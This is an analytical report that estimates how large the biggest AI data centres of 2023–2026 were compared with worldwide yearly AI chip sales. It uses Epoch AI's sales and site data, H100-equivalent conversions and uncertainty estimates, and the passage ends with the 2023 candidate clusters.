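# The largest AI training clusters of 2023–2026 as a share of the world's yearly AI chip output

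## What the share measures and how to calculate it

The share is the computing capacity of the largest AI cluster divided by the total capacity of all AI chips sold worldwide in a year. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which Nvidia sells to any buyer. Google and Amazon design custom chips, the TPU and Trainium, mostly for their own data centres.

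Training a model means passing a huge body of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers a little after each batch. The largest training run listed in mid-2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, was for xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A single Nvidia H100 working nonstop at its full rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic would need about 8,000 years to do that many, while 100,000 of them would need about a month. Developers therefore spread the work over many thousands of chips, which need very fast links between them because they have to exchange results after every step.

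Dividing a cluster's chip count by the world's yearly output shows whether the largest clusters are growing faster than the chip supply. The count alone can't show this, because everyone's chip counts are growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, which means the largest site has taken a growing share of supply only if world sales grew more slowly than that. The share also gives a rough idea of how much further the largest cluster could grow without a rise in world production. A builder with 3% of a year's chips in one place could in principle gather many times more, but a builder that already had half of them could not.

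### Sites, clusters and training runs

Epoch AI counts a group of nearby buildings as one data centre, or site, if they run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. It sets no hard limit on distance, but its rule of thumb is less than 10 km. A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one job, and a training run is one continuous effort to train one model. Epoch AI notes that the buildings of a site "may or may not be networked together", so a site may not form a single cluster. A cluster can also stretch over several sites, and a company can train a model on half a site while using the other half to answer customers' queries. The capacity of a site or a cluster is measured in operations per second, whereas the size of a run is a total number of operations, which depends on how long the run lasts as well as on how many chips it uses.

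Public estimates exist mainly for sites, because satellites can photograph buildings and cooling equipment but not the cables inside. Epoch AI also keeps an older dataset of clusters, but in early 2025 it covered only 10–20% of the world's clusters by computing power and less than 4% of Google's TPUs, according to *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025). Epoch AI's newer site database, described in its *Methodology* for data centres, covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. "Largest cluster" below therefore means the largest known site, unless the text says otherwise.

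This substitution can overstate or understate the size of the largest cluster. A site's capacity is a ceiling on any cluster that lies wholly inside it, so the largest cluster may be smaller. But the database is missing about half of the world's capacity, which could include a larger site. Nobody can rule that out, though it seems fairly unlikely for the very top of the ranking, since big sites draw news reports, require permit filings and are noticed from the air.

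### Adding up unlike chips

A site full of Trainium chips and a site full of Nvidia GPUs need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second, divided by the same figure for the H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. "Dense" excludes a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the figure on Nvidia's data sheets. The H100's dense figure is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so for a whole site:

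H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

An A100, the chip Nvidia sold before the H100, reaches 0.624 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it counts as 0.32 of an H100. The table gives figures for the main chip types, calculated by dividing each type's total computing power by the number of units in Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Rated power per chip (watts) |
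|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,200 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,400 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | 225 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 380 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 | 960 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 500 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | 750 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 700 |

Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because it understands that the major laboratories now use this format for training and that it is common in inference (running finished models). The choice hardly matters for most comparisons, since halving the width of the numbers usually lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second.

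Epoch AI itself calls H100e an imperfect proxy. The most obvious omission is memory. An H200 has 141 GB and an H100 has 80 GB, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales groups them together and gives both a value of 1. Memory and the links between chips matter a great deal for inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e also excludes networking between servers, so 100,000 chips on one fast network count the same as 100,000 in unconnected halls. Finally, it measures peak performance, but chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and breakdowns interrupt the work.

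Some of the gap between rated and actual speed cancels out in a share. If every chip in the world reached 40% of its rated speed, the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor and the share would not change. The share is distorted only when the chips at the site differ from the world's mix in how much useful work they deliver per rated operation. Measuring in H100e is therefore fairly safe for a site full of H100s in 2024, when H100s and H200s made up half of the capacity sold, but less safe for a site full of Trainium2.

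### The two shares

A site's capacity is a stock built up over months or years, while output is a flow measured per year, so dividing capacity by output gives, strictly speaking, a length of time. A share of 3.4% means that the site holds as much computing power as the world's chip designers sell in about twelve days. It does not mean that 3.4% of that year's chips went to the site, because some of the site's chips may date from earlier years.

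Since output changes from quarter to quarter, the answer depends on which year goes into the denominator. Two choices are useful:

Trailing share = the site's operating capacity on a given date ÷ H100e sold in the last four full quarters before that date

Calendar-year share = the capacity of the largest site on 31 December ÷ H100e sold in that calendar year

Colossus 1, the Memphis site of xAI (now SpaceXAI), shows how far apart they can be. It had 100,000 H100s in operation on 2 September 2024, which is 100,000 H100e. It was still the largest known site, at the same size, on 31 December. The last four full quarters before September 2024 run from July 2023 to June 2024. Summing the January 2026 sales table by quarter gives:

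| Quarter | Thousand H100e sold | In the trailing year | In calendar 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | 394 | yes | |
| Q4 2023 | 534 | yes | |
| Q1 2024 | 925 | yes | yes |
| Q2 2024 | 1,119 | yes | yes |
| Q3 2024 | 1,361 | | yes |
| Q4 2024 | 1,903 | | yes |

Chip output was about 2.97 million H100e in the trailing year and about 5.31 million in the calendar year. Dividing 100,000 by these totals gives a trailing share of 3.4% and a calendar-year share of 1.9%.

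The two shares differ only because their denominators cover different periods. Both include the first half of 2024, but the trailing year adds the second half of 2023, when designers sold 0.93 million H100e, and the calendar year adds the second half of 2024, when they sold 3.26 million. If output grows by a factor of g each year, a window that ends six months later contains √g times as many chips. Here the ratio is 5.31 ÷ 2.97, or 1.79, which corresponds to growth of about 3.2 times a year, close to the 3.3 times a year that Epoch AI fitted to sales since 2022. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the growth since 2024 at about 2.5 times a year, and even at that rate a six-month offset changes the share by a factor of about 1.6. A series that switched from one definition to the other would therefore show a jump or fall caused only by the switch.

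Growth in chip output also quickly reduces the share of any site that stops expanding. Colossus 1 was the same size in mid-December 2024 as in September, but its trailing share had fallen from 3.4% to 2.5% because the third quarter of 2024 had entered the trailing window and the third quarter of 2023 had left it.

The trailing share measures how much of the available supply a builder had gathered better than the calendar-year figure does. Chips take time to reach a data centre and begin running, and Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and deployment. The calendar-year figure for 2024 includes about half a million H100e of B200s that Nvidia sold in the last quarter, none of which could have been in Colossus 1 in September. The calendar-year figure is more convenient, though, because it gives one value per year and fits with annual sales figures.

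One could also divide a cluster's size by all chips sold so far, which compares one stock with another. Sales in the table from the start of 2022 to June 2024 total about 3.6 million H100e, and Colossus 1 equals 2.8% of that. This is close to the trailing share because sales grew so fast that the last four quarters made up more than four-fifths of the total.

The 3.4% is probably a little high. The sales table has no entries for Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024, so two of the four trailing quarters are incomplete. Epoch AI says these companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024, but in its table they account for about 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of that year. Raising the 2023 sales figures by 10% or 25% to account for the missing companies lowers the trailing share to between 3.0% and 3.3%.

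Revisions to the data can also change the share. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says that in March 2026 Epoch cut its estimate of all Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed a figure. This lowers estimated output for 2024 by only about 2–3%, and the calendar-year share still rounds to 1.9%. The cut to 2025 is larger, so shares from different years are comparable only if they are all calculated from the same data release.

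### Estimating a site's capacity

Ideally, a company discloses how many chips of each type it has installed, and multiplying each count by that chip's H100e value gives the total. For most sites, Epoch AI has to estimate the total from the site's electrical power. It finds the site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images, and tracks construction in later images. It then looks for permits, which often list the backup generators and their size, and counts the cooling units around the buildings or on the roofs.

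Cooling capacity can be used to estimate a data centre's computing power because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. At one building of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit for the same towers converts to almost exactly that figure. Dividing the cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment gives the IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment alone.

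The last step turns power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server, the network and storage)

Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, can serve as a check. Epoch AI lists it with 206 MW of IT power on 24 March 2026. A B200 is rated at 1,200 watts. Multiplying that by the overhead for Nvidia's standard rack of 72 such chips, about 1.74, gives about 2.1 kW per chip. The site's power is therefore enough for roughly 99,000 chips, or 249,000 H100e. Epoch AI's entry is about 2% higher, at 254,674 H100e.

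This step requires knowing the type of chip, and often nobody outside the company does. In that case, Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed whatever it was buying a quarter earlier. A wrong guess can make the estimate far too high or too low, because chips differ in how much computing capacity they supply per megawatt. At the end of November 2026, Abilene's chips supplied more than one and a half times as much per megawatt as those at the Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. New Carlisle had more IT power (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100e against 1,019,000).

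Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the two cases where it learned a site's actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Some initial estimates are further off. For example, Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model cannot handle some standard Amazon buildings, which have no visible cooling fans.

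Epoch AI's 80% range for a site's computing capacity is generally a factor of 1.5 either way, which is wider than its range for power. The sales estimates for one type of chip are typically uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way at 90% confidence. If the two errors are independent and the yearly total is as uncertain as the estimate for a single chip type, a share calculated for an estimated site should be within a factor of about 1.9 of the true value nine times out of ten. The assumption about the yearly total is pessimistic, because errors for different chips partly offset each other. Even so, a calculated share of 4% is hard to distinguish from one of 5%.

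## How many AI chips were sold each year

AI chip designers sold about 1.3 million H100e in 2023, 5.3 million in 2024 and 14 million in 2025. They probably sold about 26 million in the twelve months to September 2026. The large designers don't publish quarterly chip sales, so Epoch AI estimates all of these figures from company accounts, reported prices, analysts' research and occasional remarks by executives.

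The table adds up the estimates in Epoch AI's release of 28 January 2026, which is complete through the third quarter of 2025 but covers only the first few weeks of the fourth for Nvidia and Google. Rows with an asterisk are therefore partly or wholly extrapolated. The first column of figures counts Nvidia's chips, in thousands, and the others give computing capacity in thousands of H100e. A blank cell means there is no estimate, not that sales were zero.

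| Period | Nvidia chips | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD | Huawei | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 152 | 92 | 25 | | | | 117 |
| Q2 2023 | 274 | 212 | 33 | | | | 245 |
| Q3 2023 | 400 | 343 | 51 | | | | 394 |
| Q4 2023 | 466 | 450 | 84 | | | | 534 |
| **2023** | 1,292 | 1,096 | 193 | | | | **1,289** |
| Q1 2024 | 690 | 571 | 121 | 132 | 55 | 45 | 925 |
| Q2 2024 | 873 | 682 | 142 | 132 | 118 | 45 | 1,119 |
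| Q3 2024 | 1,066 | 832 | 183 | 132 | 169 | 45 | 1,361 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,208 | 1,238 | 283 | 132 | 205 | 45 | 1,903 |
| **2024** | 3,836 | 3,324 | 728 | 529 | 547 | 180 | **5,309** |
| Q1 2025 | 1,212 | 1,699 | 440 | 286 | 160 | 132 | 2,718 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,032 | 1,897 | 627 | 286 | 105 | 132 | 3,047 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,032 | 2,373 | 796 | 388 | 203 | 132 | 3,892 |
| Q4 2025* | 1,150 | 2,770 | 930 | 388 | 230 | 132 | 4,450 |
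| **2025*** | 4,430 | 8,740 | 2,790 | 1,348 | 700 | 528 | **14,100** |
| Q1 2026* | | | | | | | 5,600 |
| Q2 2026* | | | 1,000 | | | | 7,000 |
| Q3 2026* | | | 2,000 | | | | 8,800 |

For the fourth quarter of 2025, the January release only includes Nvidia's sales up to 26 October and Google's up to 2 November. If both companies had kept selling at the same daily rate until the end of December, Nvidia would have sold 2.56 million H100e and Google 0.85 million. These estimates are probably too low, because sales usually grow. If third-quarter sales had instead grown at the recent trend of 2.5 times a year, the figures would be 2.98 million and 1.00 million. The table uses the midpoint of these two estimates for each company. The release has no AMD entry for that quarter, so the table uses the midpoint between no growth and the trend.

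Epoch AI later said that designers had sold over 10 million H100e in 2025 and about 20 million in all. The resulting total for 2025 is consistent with the first figure, and the rows from 2022 to 2025 sum to about 21 million, close to the second.

Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but their combined computing capacity almost tripled. The average capacity per chip rose from 0.78 to 2.30 H100e as the Blackwell generation (B200 and B300) replaced the Hopper generation (H100 and H200). Nvidia also almost stopped selling the H20, a weak version of Hopper for the Chinese market that counts as 0.15 of an H100.

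### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia supplied about 62% of the capacity sold in 2025, so errors in its figures matter most. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's reported quarterly data-centre revenue. It counts Compute, recently 80–85% of the total, and excludes Networking, which covers cables and switches. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the following year and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. A little of this revenue comes from software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI treats 95–99% as hardware sales.

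The next step is to divide that revenue among chip types. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives share a good deal of this information on earnings calls. For example, Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter. The H20 brought in roughly 13% of compute revenue from February 2024 until the US government banned its export in April 2025.

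Dividing each type's revenue by its average price then gives an estimate of the number of chips sold. The prices are uncertain because Nvidia publishes no price list for its current chips and large buyers negotiate discounts. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, Epoch AI assumes $25,000 to $32,000. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put H100 prices at $20,000 to $23,000 late that year, but the H200 costs more, and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from whole servers. For the B200, Epoch AI assumes $33,000 to $42,000. Most B200s go into racks of 72, which analysts have priced at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, including networking and other components.

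Nvidia's first quarter of Blackwell sales, for example, ran from late October 2024 to late January 2025 and brought in $11 billion. If 97% of that was hardware and the average price was $37,000, Nvidia sold about 288,000 B200s. Sixty-five of the quarter's 91 days fell in 2024, so spreading the sales evenly puts 206,000 chips, or about 520,000 H100e, in the fourth quarter of 2024. The January release lists 201,198 chips and 508,333 H100e for that quarter.

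The split among chip types can affect the estimates as much as prices do, because Nvidia's products differ greatly in capacity per dollar. At the assumed prices, a billion dollars buys about 35,000 H100e of Hopper chips, 68,000 H100e of B200s, or 12,000 H100e of H20s. Attributing a billion dollars of revenue to B200s instead of Hopper chips nearly doubles the estimated capacity, so the estimates are least certain for late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia was selling all three in large numbers.

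### How the estimates compare with Nvidia's own counts

These calculations can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. The Blackwell figure counts the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so it equals 3 million chips as usually counted. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips for the same period.

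The close match between Epoch AI's Hopper estimate and Nvidia's disclosure is weaker evidence for the estimate than it seems, because Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit the disclosure. In January 2026 it fixed a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. The corrected code gave more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had disclosed, and Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back almost to where it had been.

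Huang put total Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip for 4 million chips. Epoch AI gets about $126 billion by applying Hopper's share to Nvidia's compute revenue, which would mean about 5 million chips at the same price. Rounding could explain part of the gap, as could server parts or the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip whose sales Epoch AI rounds down to zero.

Blackwell is the better test of the model, and the estimate for it is about 15% low. Adding the upper ends of the 90% intervals for every Blackwell entry in the January release gives 2.97 million, still just under Huang's 3 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, assumed too high a price for Blackwell, or underestimated sales of cheaper variants such as the B100.

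If Huang's two counts are right and the missing Blackwell chips are all full B200s or B300s, Nvidia had sold about 0.9 million H100e more by October 2025 than the table implies. That is 8% of its total since 2022. Nearly all the missing Blackwell capacity was sold in 2025. The correction would be smaller if many of the chips were B100s, which are less powerful.

### Google's TPUs

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it makes, but it buys them through Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and places the orders with the manufacturer. Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue every quarter. To estimate what Google paid, Epoch AI takes the share of that revenue from custom chips, which Broadcom's managers have put at 65–70%, and subtracts what other customers paid.

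In 2024 Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion, of which custom chips made up $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, said it had spent $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The same calculation gives about $12 billion for Google in 2025.

TPUs have no market price, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, which is probably around 60%. By this estimate, a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and Google pays about $4,100 for it. The v7 costs Google about $12,000.

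The split among TPU generations is less certain than the split among Nvidia's chips, because Google and Broadcom say little about it and Epoch AI relies mainly on conversations with experts. On 29 January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, after changing its assumptions about how quickly Google had moved to newer generations and lowering its figures for Broadcom's margins.

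Google's output has since grown rapidly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, totaling 2 million H100e of capacity. The number of chips rose about 65% from the previous quarter, while capacity doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. That quarter's capacity equals more than 70% of what Google bought in all of 2025.

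The estimate fits Broadcom's accounts reasonably well. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) puts Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue for its third fiscal quarter at $16.7 billion, more than three times that of a year earlier. If custom chips were still 65–70% of that revenue, they brought in about $11 billion or slightly more. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would account for $9.6 billion of this, and other customers' chips would account for the rest.

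The quarter is probably Broadcom's fiscal quarter that ended around the start of August, because Broadcom had published no later results when Somala and You wrote in November. If so, Google's figure for July through September would be even higher. Broadcom expected its AI revenue to rise to $21.7 billion in the following fiscal quarter, according to Fierce Network.

Subtracting the other customers is also getting harder. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first custom chip. On the previous quarter's call, chief executive Hock Tan said he expected shipments to two more customers to begin in late 2026 (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Some TPUs now go to Anthropic, but these still count under Google.

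### Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Trainium volumes are the least certain of the five. Amazon doesn't report quarterly revenue by chip, and it uses the chips in its own data centres instead of selling them, so Epoch AI can't divide revenue by price. For the January release, it worked backwards from the size of the large Trainium data centres and guesses about what share of Amazon's Trainium chips they held. This gave an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips for 2024 and 2025 together, which Epoch AI later cut to 1.4 million. In a note beside the entries in its release, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that the total was over 2 million.

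The figure of 1.4 million is the number of chips Amazon reported as "landed" in its results of 5 February 2026. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the figure is probably for early February rather than the end of December. For these reasons, Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10%.

Amazon's total also doesn't show when the chips arrived. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis production chart to estimate that roughly 300,000 Trainium2 chips arrived in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second half. Using these figures would lower the table's 2025 total from 14.1 million to about 13.5 million H100e. Using Huang's Blackwell count would raise the table's total by rather more than that. About 14 million is therefore still a sensible working figure for 2025, although the Amazon part of it is certainly too high.

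Amazon's other AI chips add less to the total than Trainium2. Amazon deployed between 200,000 and a million of its older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024, but even a million would equal only about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI does not count the newer Trainium3 for 2025. Amazon made that chip generally available only in December 2025, and Morgan Stanley forecast early that year that 180,000 would leave the factory by then.

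AMD's figures, like Nvidia's, come from revenue and prices. AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together, but it said that AI chip revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI had to estimate the AI share of data-centre revenue. It estimated that this share fell from about half in late 2024 to about 30% in mid-2025, then recovered.

For Huawei, Epoch AI mostly combines other analysts' counts, which vary widely. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 Ascend chips, from the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's estimate because its work is more detailed. The difference matters a great deal for judging China's progress but very little for this report, since using the Commerce Department's number would lower the estimate of world output in 2025 by only about 3%.

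### How fast output has grown

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that growth had been 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) gave a rate of about 2.5 times a year in October, but only for the period since 2024. That period excludes 2023, when growth was roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI.

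The two results are compatible because the January trend line covered both the surge of 2023 and the slower growth after it. The table shows the same slowdown. Nvidia and Google together sold 5.9 times as much capacity in the first quarter of 2024 as in the first quarter of 2023. Over the next six quarters, sales by all five designers grew 4.2-fold, or 2.6-fold a year.

In 2023, Nvidia sold three times as many chips in the last quarter as in the first, and the average chip's capacity rose by 60% as the H100 replaced the A100. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. That estimate covers only Nvidia and measures the accumulated total rather than yearly sales, but it suggests that 2023 was the exception and that growth since then has been closer to normal.

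The data has no entries for Amazon, AMD and Huawei before 2024, which may also have pushed up the January rate a little. Total sales appear to jump by 73% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first of 2024, while Nvidia's and Google's sales rose by 30%. Epoch AI thinks the effect on the growth rate is probably minimal. If the three companies had held a quarter of the market throughout 2022 and 2023, as they did in early 2024, the fitted rate would have been about 2.9 times a year instead of 3.3, but their share was probably smaller.

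Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

The 2026 totals in the table are projections from the estimate for the end of 2025, assuming output kept growing 2.5 times a year, or 26% a quarter. The total for the four quarters to September 2026 is 26 million H100e. Growth of 2.0 times a year would give 24 million and growth of 3.3 times a year would give 29 million, so a large error in the growth rate changes the total by only 10–15%. If the trend holds through December, sales for calendar year 2026 will be about 33 million.

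*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports 2.6-fold yearly growth in 8-bit computing capacity. If this figure covers all the chips sold so far, the extrapolation fits it too, since the table's cumulative total grows by a similar factor, from 16.5 million H100e at the end of September 2025 to about 42 million a year later.

The individual quarters of 2026 are less reliable than their sum, because real sales don't rise smoothly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that the doubling of TPU shipments helped sustain the 2.5-fold growth rate. The extra million H100e of TPUs would alone account for more than half of the table's increase between the second and third quarters.

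### How large the errors could be

The 90% interval for a single chip type typically spans a factor of 1.5 either way, but Nvidia's intervals are narrower. For the third quarter of 2025, the estimate for B300s is 1.37 million H100e, with an interval of 1.16 million to 1.61 million, while the interval for Google's new TPU v7 is 56,000 to 183,000.

The total is more certain than most of its parts. For that quarter, the lower ends of the intervals add up to 3.2 million H100e and the upper ends to 4.7 million, against a central estimate of 3.9 million. So even if every chip type were at the same end of its interval, the total would be off by at most about 20%. However, Amazon's entries have no intervals, so these sums treat them as exact. The sums also don't account for mistakes in the method itself, such as the Trainium2 error.

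Epoch AI's revisions show in practice how far its estimates can move. The first release of the database, on 8 January 2026, put the world's total at over 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Three weeks later, the TPU revision alone added about 0.8 million, and in March the Trainium2 cut removed about 0.7 million. Epoch AI has kept updating the database, most recently on 24 November 2026, so its current quarterly estimates may differ somewhat from those in the table.

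Converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters adds a smaller error. Nvidia's and Broadcom's fiscal quarters end about a month after the calendar ones, and Epoch AI converts them by assuming that a company sells at a constant rate within each quarter. This works badly when a new product is just starting to ship. Nvidia probably sold more B200s in January 2025 than in November 2024, but the conversion treats the two months alike. Every 50,000 B200s counted in 2024 but sold in January 2025 make the 2024 total about 2% too high. In steadier periods, the errors at the start and end of a four-quarter sum partly offset each other.

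The database leaves out some designers, whose chips Epoch AI believes make up less than 10% of the world's stock of AI computing power. They include Meta, which has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, most of them probably much weaker than an H100. Also missing are Microsoft, which has a custom chip, Intel, which has struggled to sell its Gaudi line, and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, which sell specialised hardware in unknown numbers. Epoch AI added the Chinese designer Cambricon to the database after January, but its roughly 110,000 chips in 2025 come to less than 30,000 H100e, about 0.2% of that year's output.

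Finally, the table counts chips when designers deliver them, not when they start running. With a lag of one quarter and sales growing 26% a quarter, about a fifth fewer chips start running in a year than are sold. Dividing a site's capacity by newly running chips would therefore raise its share by about a quarter, for example from 4% to 5%. As long as the lag and growth rate stayed the same, every site's share would rise by roughly the same proportion, so the trend would hardly change.

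## The largest clusters of 2023 and early 2024

The largest AI cluster at the end of 2023 probably had about 25,000 H100e, or 3% of trailing output and 2% of the capacity sold in calendar 2023. This is the least certain estimate in the series, mostly because Microsoft and Google, the most likely owners of the largest cluster, disclosed little about their systems. The evidence is consistent with anything from about 14,000 to 50,000 H100e.

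The table lists the main candidates. "Running" means there is evidence that the chips are operating, and "announced" means there is only a plan or an offer.

| System | Chips | Date | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GPT-4 system | about 25,000 A100 | 2022 | 7,900 | running, but chip count unofficial |
| Google's demonstration job | 50,944 TPU v5e | November 2023 | 10,100 | running |
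| Microsoft's Eagle | 14,400 H100 | November 2023 | 14,400 | running, part of a larger system |
| Amazon's cloud clusters | 20,000 H100 | 2023 | 20,000 | announced |
| Inflection's cluster | 22,000 H100 | 2023 | 22,000 | announced |
| Google's H100 cloud clusters | about 26,000 H100 | 2023 | 26,000 | announced |
| Google's Papillion site | unknown number of TPUs | August 2024 | 80,000 | running, but size estimated |

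### Microsoft's system for GPT-4

In 2022 Microsoft delivered the system that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, but its public statements, collected in Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*, don't give the number of chips. The usual estimate of about 25,000 A100s comes from SemiAnalysis, which pieced together an account of GPT-4 from many sources. SemiAnalysis also estimated that the run took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations and lasted 90 to 100 days, according to a July summary by the investing platform LongPort (2023).

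These numbers are consistent. An A100 can do 0.312 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 25,000 of them could do 6.1 to 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The run would have needed 32–35% of this, which is a realistic rate. This is only weak support for the chip count, because someone may have calculated one of the numbers from the others. TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, gives only "tens of thousands" of A100s for the machine behind ChatGPT. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) says OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 in Iowa, where Microsoft said in September 2023 that it had one of the world's largest supercomputers.

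The system equals about 7,900 H100e. When it was new, in 2022, that was 2.8% of the 283,000 H100e in Epoch AI's sales table for the calendar year. The table lacks Nvidia's sales in January 2022 and Google's purchases before November of that year. Filling these gaps at the rates of the months that followed lowers the share to about 2.1%. By the end of 2023, the same chips equalled 0.9% of trailing output.

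### Google's 50,944-chip job

In November 2023 Google ran a training job on 50,944 TPU v5e chips. In *Google Cloud demonstrates the world’s largest distributed training job*, Anantharaman (2023) claims only that it was the largest publicly disclosed training job for large language models by number of chips. The v5e is a modest chip, which Google Cloud describes in *Enabling next-generation AI workloads* as its most cost-efficient TPU. The cluster had a peak of 20 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, or about 10,100 H100e.

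Anantharaman points out that Google's cluster had more chips than Frontier, a US government supercomputer with 37,888 AMD GPUs. Google's cluster also had more computing power than Frontier, which comes to about 7,300 H100e. But having more chips doesn't always mean having more computing power. Microsoft's Eagle had fewer than a third as many chips as Google's cluster but about 40% more computing power. Google's cluster ranks first by number of chips, followed by Frontier, the GPT-4 system and Eagle, but Eagle ranks first by H100e.

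The job is still useful evidence because it is one of the few cases from 2023 where the owner showed that all the chips could work together. Google linked 199 pods of 256 chips each over its data-centre network and trained test models with 16 billion to 128 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In 8-bit arithmetic, the full cluster reached 5.32 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 27% of its peak. But the job demonstrated a new cloud product, so Google may well have had larger clusters that it did not describe.

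### Announced and running H100 clusters

There is similar proof for Eagle, which Microsoft entered in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers by a standard benchmark. Microsoft ran the test on 1,800 servers with eight H100s each, and Eagle came third in November 2023. Lockwood reports that Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer at Microsoft, later described Eagle as a "slice" and a "tiny fraction" of a larger machine that the company was bringing online.

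If "tiny fraction" meant a tenth, the full machine would have had 144,000 H100s, but it almost certainly wasn't that large by the end of 2023. Nvidia had sold about 506,000 H100s by the end of September, roughly the number that could have been running in December, and 144,000 would be 28% of them. Pilz and colleagues use an estimate that Microsoft provided about 19% of Nvidia's revenue in 2023. At that share, Microsoft would have had about 96,000 H100s in total, and even a cluster of 50,000 would have used about half of them. So 50,000 is a reasonable upper limit for the largest cluster at the end of the year.

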